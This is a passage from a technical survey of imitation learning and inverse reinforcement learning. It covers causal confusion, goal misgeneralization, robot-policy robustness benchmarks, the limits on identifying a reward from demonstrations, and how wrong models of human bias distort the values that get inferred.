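Running the policies requires a reward signal, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary, and a setting where bad actions are acceptable. With a driving policy that ignores pedestrians, the flaw would show up when the car hit one. The method also works less well when the factors are mixed together, and de Haan and colleagues tested it only in fairly simple simulations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which a run begins, so they don't need to question the demonstrator or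 use rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a factor that influenced the demonstrator. They applied it to two small control problems.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes this diagnosis. It treats such failures as distribution shift rather than a problem of causality, and argues that engineers should measure and correct the shift directly. The two views overlap in practice, because DAgger has the expert label states that the learner itself reaches, and these would include states with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off.

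### Following the wrong guide

A learner can also mistake the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, it was often accompanied by a partner bot that knew the order. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, not by cloning, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. Following the partner earned no reward in itself, but it was the easiest way to find the order.

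The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, had already reported that the agent repeated an incorrect path even after the guide had left.

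Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the skills carry over to the new situation but the behaviour fits a different goal from the intended one. By contrast, when they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of skill. In training, the partner was always right, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" led to the same behaviour, and the agent could not tell from correct rewards which of the two to learn. The case does not show how common such failures are, and Shah and colleagues built several of their other examples on purpose.

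### Moving the camera, the robot and the soup

Tests of robot policies trained on large demonstration sets show similar problems. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Many research groups test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where success rates above 90% are common. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly.

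Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the scene at a time for ten models. Three of the strongest on the original tasks had these success rates:

| Change to the scene | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera position, angle or distance | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Robot arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
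| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Added or moved objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |

A drop in this table does not by itself prove causal confusion. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, so a policy that attends to the right object may still misjudge its position. Results from changing the instruction are stronger evidence. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks and clearly worse only on the longest ones. Fei and colleagues also asked models for a different object, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

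Zhou and colleagues found that a model told to pick up the salad dressing would grasp a can of soup standing in its place. It closed its gripper on air when nothing was there, and it fetched the dressing when its instruction was a string of random letters. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, always failed once an object had moved more than about 0.2 simulator units, while a stronger one, π0.5, lasted to about 0.4. In one group of tasks with altered positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, and the other two never did.

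These models had evidently learned where the hand usually goes in a familiar scene. But not every cue affected every model, since several largely ignored extra objects placed nearby.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately built a false correlation into demonstrations for a real robot. One set paired camera view A with one object and its instruction, and another paired view B with a different object and instruction. When the researchers gave the second instruction under view A, π0 carried out the first instruction instead. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with the pairings swapped.

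### What more varied data can and cannot fix

The usual reply is that such correlations disappear when the data are varied enough, and good evidence supports this. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both views, success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%. Adding synthetic images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55%. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent trained on 25-step runs kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step runs, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

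The arrangement of the data matters as much as the amount of variety. Xing and colleagues measure how much the camera view and the task reveal about each other on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large datasets that share no views and no tasks, the value is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of views and of tasks within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. With one view and one task in each dataset, C is 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the value falls to a third. It does not reach zero, because the view still reveals which dataset a recording came from. If both datasets contain the same tasks in the same proportions, it drops to zero however much the views differ, as long as views and tasks are independent within each dataset. Conversely, when the researchers increased the number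 of views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, success outside the training pairings fell to zero.

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from varied scenes. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the arm's starting pose. The same automated procedure generated the training and test scenes, so the gains are weak evidence of how the model would handle kinds of change that nobody included. *ΔWAM* (2026), which uses a different training method, reports 96.2% success under changes to the starting pose, so the earlier low rate was not a permanent limit. Its overall rate on LIBERO-Plus is 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, and it still has difficulty with moved cameras and large rearrangements. Testing continues with benchmarks such as *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which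 compares each policy with its own performance in the unchanged scene.

Some correlations persist however many ordinary demonstrations are collected, because the action itself produces them. The brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes, whatever the road or weather. More recordings add more first frames of braking, when the light is not yet on, but they also add proportionally more frames in which the light correctly predicts what the driver does. Separating the light from the reason for braking requires an intervention, such as covering the light or asking the driver what to do in states that the learner has caused.

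More data also cannot make up for hidden causes, like the sound of the kettle in the previous section. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a simulated case in which the demonstrator had information that the learner lacked. The learner did as well as possible when the hidden circumstances had the same distribution as in the recordings, and did worse the more that distribution changed. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* rejects the causal explanation for most failures, but accepts that hidden causes do harm even with unlimited data.

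Other correlations hold because some condition never changed while the data were collected. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it keeps booking them even though she would rather meet by video. Training data from a pandemic would have distinguished meeting where Alice prefers from meeting in a restaurant, but someone would have had to think of including it.

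In good demonstrations, what the demonstrator does is always acceptable, so the learner can't tell "do what people do" from "do what is acceptable". Watching a thousand more careful people wash up wouldn't help. The suggested fix for the sphere-visiting agent was to train it with a wider range of partners, including some who are wrong, so that it would learn when not to follow.

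## Can the goal behind the behaviour be recovered from it?

A robot has to carry towels to a room at the far end of a building. It can take a hallway in 2 steps, go through a nursery in 4, or go round the outside in 10. The demonstrator takes the hallway in every recording, but one day the hallway is blocked.

A cloned policy would still head for the hallway, but an inferred reward would let the robot plan another route, as it could in an unfamiliar kitchen. This is the best argument for inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long made the same argument about people. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting, which holds that people decide differently when economic policy changes, so a model of their past decisions will not predict their next ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability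 from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades, whose effect depends on what investors want from trading. Their present trades do not fully reveal this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a favourable assessment from driving, where inferred rewards have guided vehicles through surroundings that were not in the demonstrations.

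The robot still has to infer the right goal. Here are two candidates, with the total reward that each gives to each route:

| Route | Plain reward: each step costs 1 | Nursery reward: each step costs 1, and entering the nursery costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | −2 | −2 |
| Nursery | −4 | −104 |
| Outdoors | −10 | −10 |

The hallway is the best route under both rewards, so both explain the recordings equally well. If the hallway is blocked, the robot goes through the nursery under the plain reward and outdoors under the nursery reward.

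### The inequalities a reward must satisfy

If c is the penalty for entering the nursery and the demonstrator always picks the best route, their choice shows that 2 ≤ 4 + c, so c is at least −2. Every value from −2 upwards fits the recordings, including negative values, which would mean the demonstrator is slightly fond of the nursery. After the blockage, the robot should go outdoors only if 4 + c is more than 10, so only if c is more than 6. The recordings fit values of c both above and below 6, so they don't determine which route the robot should take.

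Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, for any environment with finitely many states. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action a, and let a₁ stand for whatever the demonstrator does in each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition roughly as follows:

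1. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_a₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The demonstrated action is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. That means P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every action a, in every state.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

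Setting R to zero everywhere turns the last line into 0 ≥ 0, which is always true. With no reward anywhere, nobody could have done better than the demonstrator. A reward that is the same in every state also satisfies the inequality, and so does any solution multiplied by ten.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates these trivial cases from a more serious one, in which the behaviour is optimal under two rewards that really differ, such as the plain reward and the nursery reward. Ng and Russell's rule picks the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but one that has little to do with what the demonstrator wants, because a penalty on the outdoor route can widen the hallway's lead just as a penalty on the nursery can.

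Cao and colleagues point out another solution that always fits when the reward may depend on the action, which is to reward each action the demonstrator took and no others. With this reward, IRL is no better than cloning. The robot would keep trying to enter the blocked hallway because that action is still rewarded.

### What occasional detours reveal

People do not always take the best route, and their lapses carry information. The *Boltzmann-rational* model assumes that a demonstrator takes bad actions less often the worse they are:

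π(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best action.

*Maximum-entropy* IRL uses a closely related model. In its causal form, the demonstrator maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) / β],

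where the entropy H is larger when the demonstrator spreads their choices over more actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend this as a rough picture of people with limited attention. A traveller may take a direct train in preference to a slightly faster journey with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster one.

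In the towel example the only real choice is at the start, so both models give the same predictions:

| Route | Plain reward, β = 1 | Nursery reward, β = 1 | Plain reward, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 88% | 99.97% | 99.75% |
| Nursery | 12% | practically 0% | 0.25% |
| Outdoors | 0.03% | 0.03% | practically 0% |

Under a reward of zero everywhere, the demonstrator would take each route a third of the time, so a run of hallway walks rules that reward out. If β is 1, the probability of 100 hallway walks in a row is about three in a million under the plain reward and 97% under the nursery reward. A designer who knew that β was 1 could therefore be confident that the demonstrator was avoiding the nursery.

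But if β is 3, the plain reward gives the same 100 walks a probability of 78%, so they are hardly evidence. A careful demonstrator rarely takes a worse route, so their recordings contain little information about which worse routes they would mind more. The designer usually has to guess β too, and the inference depends on people's mistakes following the assumed pattern.

### What unlimited recordings leave open

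Even perfect data and a correct noise model do not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues proved this for the maximum-entropy model. Suppose we know the exact probability π(a | s) of every action in every state, as well as β, γ and the way the environment works. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

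with the sum running over the possible next states s′, produces exactly the observed policy. Every reward that produces this policy has this form for some v, and v is the value that the reward gives to each state.

Counting the unknowns shows why. With 100 states and four actions, a reward contains 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values v(s), one for each state. An action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the demonstrator's choices show only the combined effect of the two.

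Later theory has extended this result without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for continuous states and actions, in which the reward can also take any value wherever the demonstrator has no chance of going.

The way to move between these rewards is *potential shaping*. Pick a number φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and change the reward for each move from s to s′ to

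R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

For example, start from the plain reward with γ = 0.9. Give the first room of the nursery a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The rewards along the nursery route become:

| Step on the nursery route | Discount weight | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the first room | 1 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Out of the first room | 0.9 | −1 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
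| Third step | 0.81 | −1 | −1 |
| Fourth step | 0.729 | −1 | −1 |
| Discounted total | | −3.44 | −3.44 |

The shaped reward gives the robot a bonus for entering the nursery, then subtracts the whole bonus at the next step. The hallway still totals −1.90 and the outdoor route −6.51, so the hallway is still best. The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over a route of k steps from s₀ to s_k, the added terms sum to γᵏφ(s_k) − φ(s₀). If the destination has a potential of zero, this sum is −φ(s₀) for every route from the same starting point. Adding the same amount to every route cannot change which is best.

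The 100-point nursery penalty is a different kind of change, because the robot never gets those points back. Under the noise model, enough recordings would reveal the penalty, since nearly all of the demonstrator's rare detours would be outdoors. But no number of recordings from the same building would distinguish the shaped reward from the plain one.

### When the wrong reward does no harm

Potential shaping hardly matters if the robot does the same job in the same building. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator follows either noise model, a reward inferred from their exact policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so a robot that optimises the inferred reward will behave as well as one that optimises the true reward. They also note that people who use IRL only to imitate need not care whether it finds the demonstrator's real motives, as long as the imitation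 improves.

A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals less. If they divide their time among all the actions tied for best, their behaviour identifies the best policies, but it doesn't show how the others rank except in the very smallest problems. In the towel example, it shows that the hallway comes first but not whether the nursery or the outdoors comes second, which matters only if someone blocks the hallway.

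Potential shaping can also cause trouble after a change. Suppose someone locks the nursery and leaves the hallway open. Under the plain reward, the robot still takes the hallway. But if it has learned the shaped reward as a function of the state and action, it gets 8 points for the action "go into the nursery" even when the door is locked. Pushing at the door leaves the robot where it was, so it can push again and never loses the 11 points for leaving. Pushing for ever has a discounted total of 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the robot would keep pushing at the door.

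The designer can avoid this by rewarding the agent for arriving in a room instead of for trying to enter it. Potential shaping then preserves the best policies in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But Skalse and Abate show that this leaves another gap. If doors never stuck in the recordings, the reward for pushing a door and staying put could be anything. More generally, the data determine only the average reward over the places where an action may lead, so the reward for each place can vary as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*.

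Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square to the right or on either of the two squares diagonally to the right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these landings. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs for moves to the left, they lead to identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands where it aims, the first makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

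Changing how much the future counts can have a similar effect. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the hallway route has a total reward of −1.5. The shaped total for the nursery route is 8 − 5.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 ≈ 2.1, so the robot goes through the nursery. The mismatch between the discount factors adds (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 to the nursery total. This amount grows with the potential, so with a big enough potential, even a tiny change in the discount factor would reverse the robot's choice.

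Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in how the environment behaves, however small, some pair of rewards that fit the same data are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

These theorems describe the worst case. They show that a bad reward is among those that fit, but they don't show that an algorithm will choose it, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates can help. An algorithm that favours simple rewards would probably never reward a robot for pushing at a locked door. But it would also favour a penalty of 1 per step over the same penalty plus 100 for entering the nursery, which is the wrong choice if babies are asleep there. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives estimation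 a single target by choosing the least-squares reward among those that fit. This makes it possible to prove how fast the estimate approaches the target with more data, but the target is chosen by convention.

### What more demonstrators and environments can settle

The easiest way to find out about the nursery is to record the demonstrator when the hallway is blocked. If the demonstrator always chooses the best route and goes outdoors, c must be at least 6. Recording more walks down the open hallway could not establish this.

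Cao and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea. If two demonstrators have the same reward but sufficiently different discount factors or environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Changing the discount factor helps separate what an action earns now from what it leads to later. In the towel example, a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 would make it possible to tell the two rewards apart, because they would prefer the nursery under the shaped reward but still prefer the hallway under the plain one.

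Cao and colleagues stated "differ enough" as a condition that is hard to check, and Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent calculation. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side, where the superscripts refer to the two demonstrators' environments, then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown values, n for each demonstrator, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, identifying the reward requires that the actions affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways.

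Passing this test in theory may not be enough. Designers have to estimate the policies and often the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Two demonstrators with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 differ in theory, but in the towel example the shaped reward would change the nursery's total by only 0.1 for the second demonstrator. With β = 1, that changes the predicted share of nursery walks by about 1.5 percentage points, which would take thousands of walks to detect.

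Under some conditions, a single demonstrator is enough to identify the reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with a fixed number of steps, and Cao and colleagues extended their analysis to environments with chance events. The reward must stay the same throughout the task, and the demonstrator must follow the maximum-entropy model. With one step left, the demonstrator considers only the reward for that step and the final reward. With more steps left, they also consider where each action leads. Comparing their early and late choices therefore gives much the same information as comparing two people who discount future rewards differently.

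This method can fail if the environment forces the demonstrator through groups of states in a fixed cycle. For example, if every move on a chessboard goes from a black square to a white one or back, a designer could add a bonus to all the black squares and subtract a matching amount from all the white ones without changing any choice. When actions have predictable results, the method works if the task is long enough and the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and reach every other state from it.

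All these results require some knowledge about the demonstrators. The two-demonstrator theorem assumes that both share one reward, so it does not apply to two members of a household who feel differently about the nursery. It also assumes that the designer knows how each demonstrator discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when the discount factors are unknown. In a toy problem with only two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that reproduced the behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards gave large errors on new tasks. The experiment was small, but it suggests that rewards that transfer badly also occur outside worst-case proofs.

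Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from demonstrations, however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, one that people's actions don't affect, such as the weather. Recordings may show that people take an umbrella when it rains, but not how much they would give up for a dry day, because nothing they do can bring one about. This is harmless while nobody can control the variable, but a machine that later gained some influence over it would have no evidence about what people wanted.

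Rolland and colleagues also show that when a reward is built from chosen features, using fewer features makes the weights easier to identify, but a shorter list leaves out more of what people care about.

Researchers therefore often look for a reward that produces the right behaviour, even if it is not the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's strategy, and looks for any reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. Observing a single fixed pair of strategies can be too little to find even such a reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators also produces optimal behaviour in a third environment.

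The robot with the towels does not need the exact penalty c for entering the nursery either. If it has seen the demonstrator go outdoors when the hallway was blocked, it can infer that c is at least 6. That justifies the detour in any similar building where going outdoors takes up to six steps more than going through the nursery. If the detour is 20 steps longer, the recordings are not enough to determine which way to go.

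## What happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Suppose the demonstrator with the towels walks through the nursery every day, although the hallway is open and two steps shorter. If they always take the best route, then 4 + c ≤ 2, so c is at most −2 and they must like going through the nursery. But perhaps they heard last month that the hallway was blocked and never heard that it had reopened. In that case they were choosing only between the nursery and the outdoor route, so 4 + c ≤ 10, and c could be anything up to 6. A robot that assumes they knew the hallway was open will carry towels past sleeping babies, even if they would rather it used the hallway.

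Every IRL method needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for how a person's reward produces their actions. The results in the previous section assumed that the designer had the right one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that the usual models (always optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy) are far simpler than people, and that researchers have found measurable differences between recorded human behaviour and behaviour generated from these models.

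### Closed cafés, late papers and boring work

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans collected everyday cases in which a wrong model of a person leads to wrong inferences about their values. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes they knew it was closed, the best explanation is that they wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each possibility implies a different preference.

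Observers can also be wrong about which actions a person had available. If an observer wrongly thinks a person could have helped, they may conclude that the person preferred not to. Labeling videos is also difficult. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the labeling software has to classify the blow as either a choice or something that just happened. An IRL algorithm cannot check that label because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

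Steinhardt and Evans also ran an inference about whether Alice cares about a tedious paper, which she has nine days to write and writes on the last. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for random lapses assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated all nine days as noise. A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, so that starting tomorrow looks best every day. That model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

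Long plans make a person's values hard to infer even when the person is rational. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error about how the person pursues it may bring its accuracy below 99%. A designer who chose the more accurate model would then choose the wrong one, which would mispredict the person's behavior as soon as a short cut to the goal appeared. The available data make this problem worse, because many records are short snapshots of many different people, and the long ones mostly cover online activity. A long record might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed.

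### One behaviour, many planners

A designer might hope to infer the values and the mistakes together. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by two parts, a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases, and turns a reward into a policy:

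p(R) = π.

Recordings can reveal π at best. Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that the observer already knows it perfectly, and ask which pairs of planner and reward would produce it. For someone washing a cup, these all would:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: sensible, with some biases | Clean cups are good | They want a clean cup and are fairly good at getting one |
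| Ordinary planner reversed | Clean cups are bad | They want a dirty cup and fail systematically |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action they take, 0 for any other | They want to make exactly these movements |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action they take, 0 for any other | They dislike every movement they make |
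| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | They want nothing |

The second row works because the reversed planner, −p, negates any reward it is given, so −p with −R behaves as p does with R. The last row shows that any reward can fit, since an indifferent planner would behave the same way with any reward in place of 0. Unlike the ambiguities in the previous section, this one can remain no matter how many environments we observe the person in.

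A robot that acts on the wrong pair can do great harm. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, derives a bound by comparing a reward with its negative, since the recordings cannot rule out either. Take the reward R with the widest gap between the best and worst totals that any policy can earn, say 10 and −10. The largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best total, is then 20. Suppose the robot's policy earns 4 under R. If the person's true reward is −R, the robot earns −4 when it could have earned 10, a regret of 14. If the policy instead earns a negative total under R, the regret is more than 10 when R is the true reward. Whatever the robot does, its regret under one of the two rewards is at least 10, half the maximum.

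### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate π, since a short program only has to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
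2. A short program can also turn π into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent pair. For the indifferent pair, it only has to add "return this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of 0. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs, so an ordinary pair and its reverse are about equally complex.
4. A reasonable pair, one that matches people's judgements about what somebody wants and where they go wrong, contains a lot of information that π does not. It is therefore more complex than the absurd pairs.

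Mindermann and Armstrong prove the second and third steps for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. (Someone could design a language that encodes the reasonable pair as "0", but that would build in the answer.) They only conjecture the fourth step. One of their supporting examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a description of somebody's biases depends partly on who writes it.

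Even if the conjecture is false, favoring simpler explanations does not help much. After the third step, "this person wants clean cups" is practically as simple an explanation as "this person wants dirty cups and always fails to get them."

### How far do ordinary assumptions reach?

People often agree about each other's motives. When they see someone washing cups, for example, they assume the person wants clean cups. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Despite their theorem, they hope that a small set of such assumptions would let an algorithm learn the rest from data.

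Modest assumptions exclude the absurd pairs. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed, anti-greedy and indifferent planners. It doesn't rule out the greedy pair, because a person who wants to make exactly the movements they make always gets what they want. Ruling that pair out takes another assumption, for example that people mostly care about results rather than movements.

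This still does not settle whether the towel demonstrator likes walking through the nursery. A sensible person might take that route because they enjoy it or because they have not heard that the hallway is open. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity in an earlier simulation study, where an algorithm inferred an agent's restaurant preferences from its routes around a small town. The algorithm did well, but it considered only six planners, none of them absurd. Even then, it could sometimes conclude only that the agent either made very noisy choices or failed to foresee temptation.

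Steinhardt and Evans think the hardest cases are those where a wrong theory of someone's values predicts everything they do. Bob is a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment worked for everyone. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. People who know something about addiction may still doubt the theory, and would not want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans do not think a formal assumption can easily capture this insight. They mention proposals to rely more on choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but building a safe and workable algorithm on that basis was an open problem.

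### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can write down the right planner, a neural network might be able to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping onto a bad square. Each type also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model.

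The impossibility theorem applies here too, so the researchers added assumptions. All their methods assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. One method first learns the planner from 7,000 grids where the rewards are known, then uses it to infer the unknown rewards on 1,000 others. Another starts with a network trained to imitate optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. The score is the reward that an optimal robot would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum. A *naive* demonstrator is one who does not foresee giving in to temptation:

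| Method | Average of all 12 demonstrators | Naive | Naive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67% | 86% | 53% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Start near optimal, then learn planner and rewards | 86% | 88% | 76% |
| Learn planner and rewards from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume an optimal demonstrator, with exact planning | 72% | 96% | 48% |

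The first five methods use a neural network as the planner, and learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. But the network plans only approximately. The method in the last row uses an exact calculation instead, and it does better than the learned planners on the naive demonstrator even though it wrongly assumes that this demonstrator is optimal. A naive demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and the robot only needs to learn which square that is. The exact method fails badly when the demonstrator also acts partly at random. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need both learned and assumed biases, at least until neural planners improved.

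The method that learned everything from scratch illustrates the theorem in practice. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It had found an incorrect combination of planner and reward that still produced the right behaviour, and a test of its predictions would have made it look like the best method. No people took part in these experiments, and people may have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption all the methods share.

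A demonstrator's bias can even help an observer learn what they value, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward they prefer. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from this person than from the rational one.

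### Which wrong models do little harm?

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors in the behavioural model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They distinguish between getting the best policy right and ranking all the policies correctly:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policy | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
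| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Some others besides a wrong β, with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

A wrong β is harmless if the designer knows the exact probability of every action, because it then changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If the demonstrator's β is 3 and the designer assumes 1, every inferred difference in reward is three times too large, but the order stays the same. With only 100 walks down the hallway, as in the previous section, the designer can only estimate those probabilities, so the guess about β still matters a great deal.

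To see the difference between the two columns, suppose the towel demonstrator takes the hallway 90% of the time, the nursery 9% and the outdoor route 1%. They would rather go outdoors than disturb the babies, but dislike putting on a coat. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the hallway as the best route, but it ranks the nursery above the outdoor route, so the robot behaves well until someone blocks the hallway and it goes through the nursery instead. With Alice, the model gets even the best policy wrong, because on most days she does not do what would be best for her.

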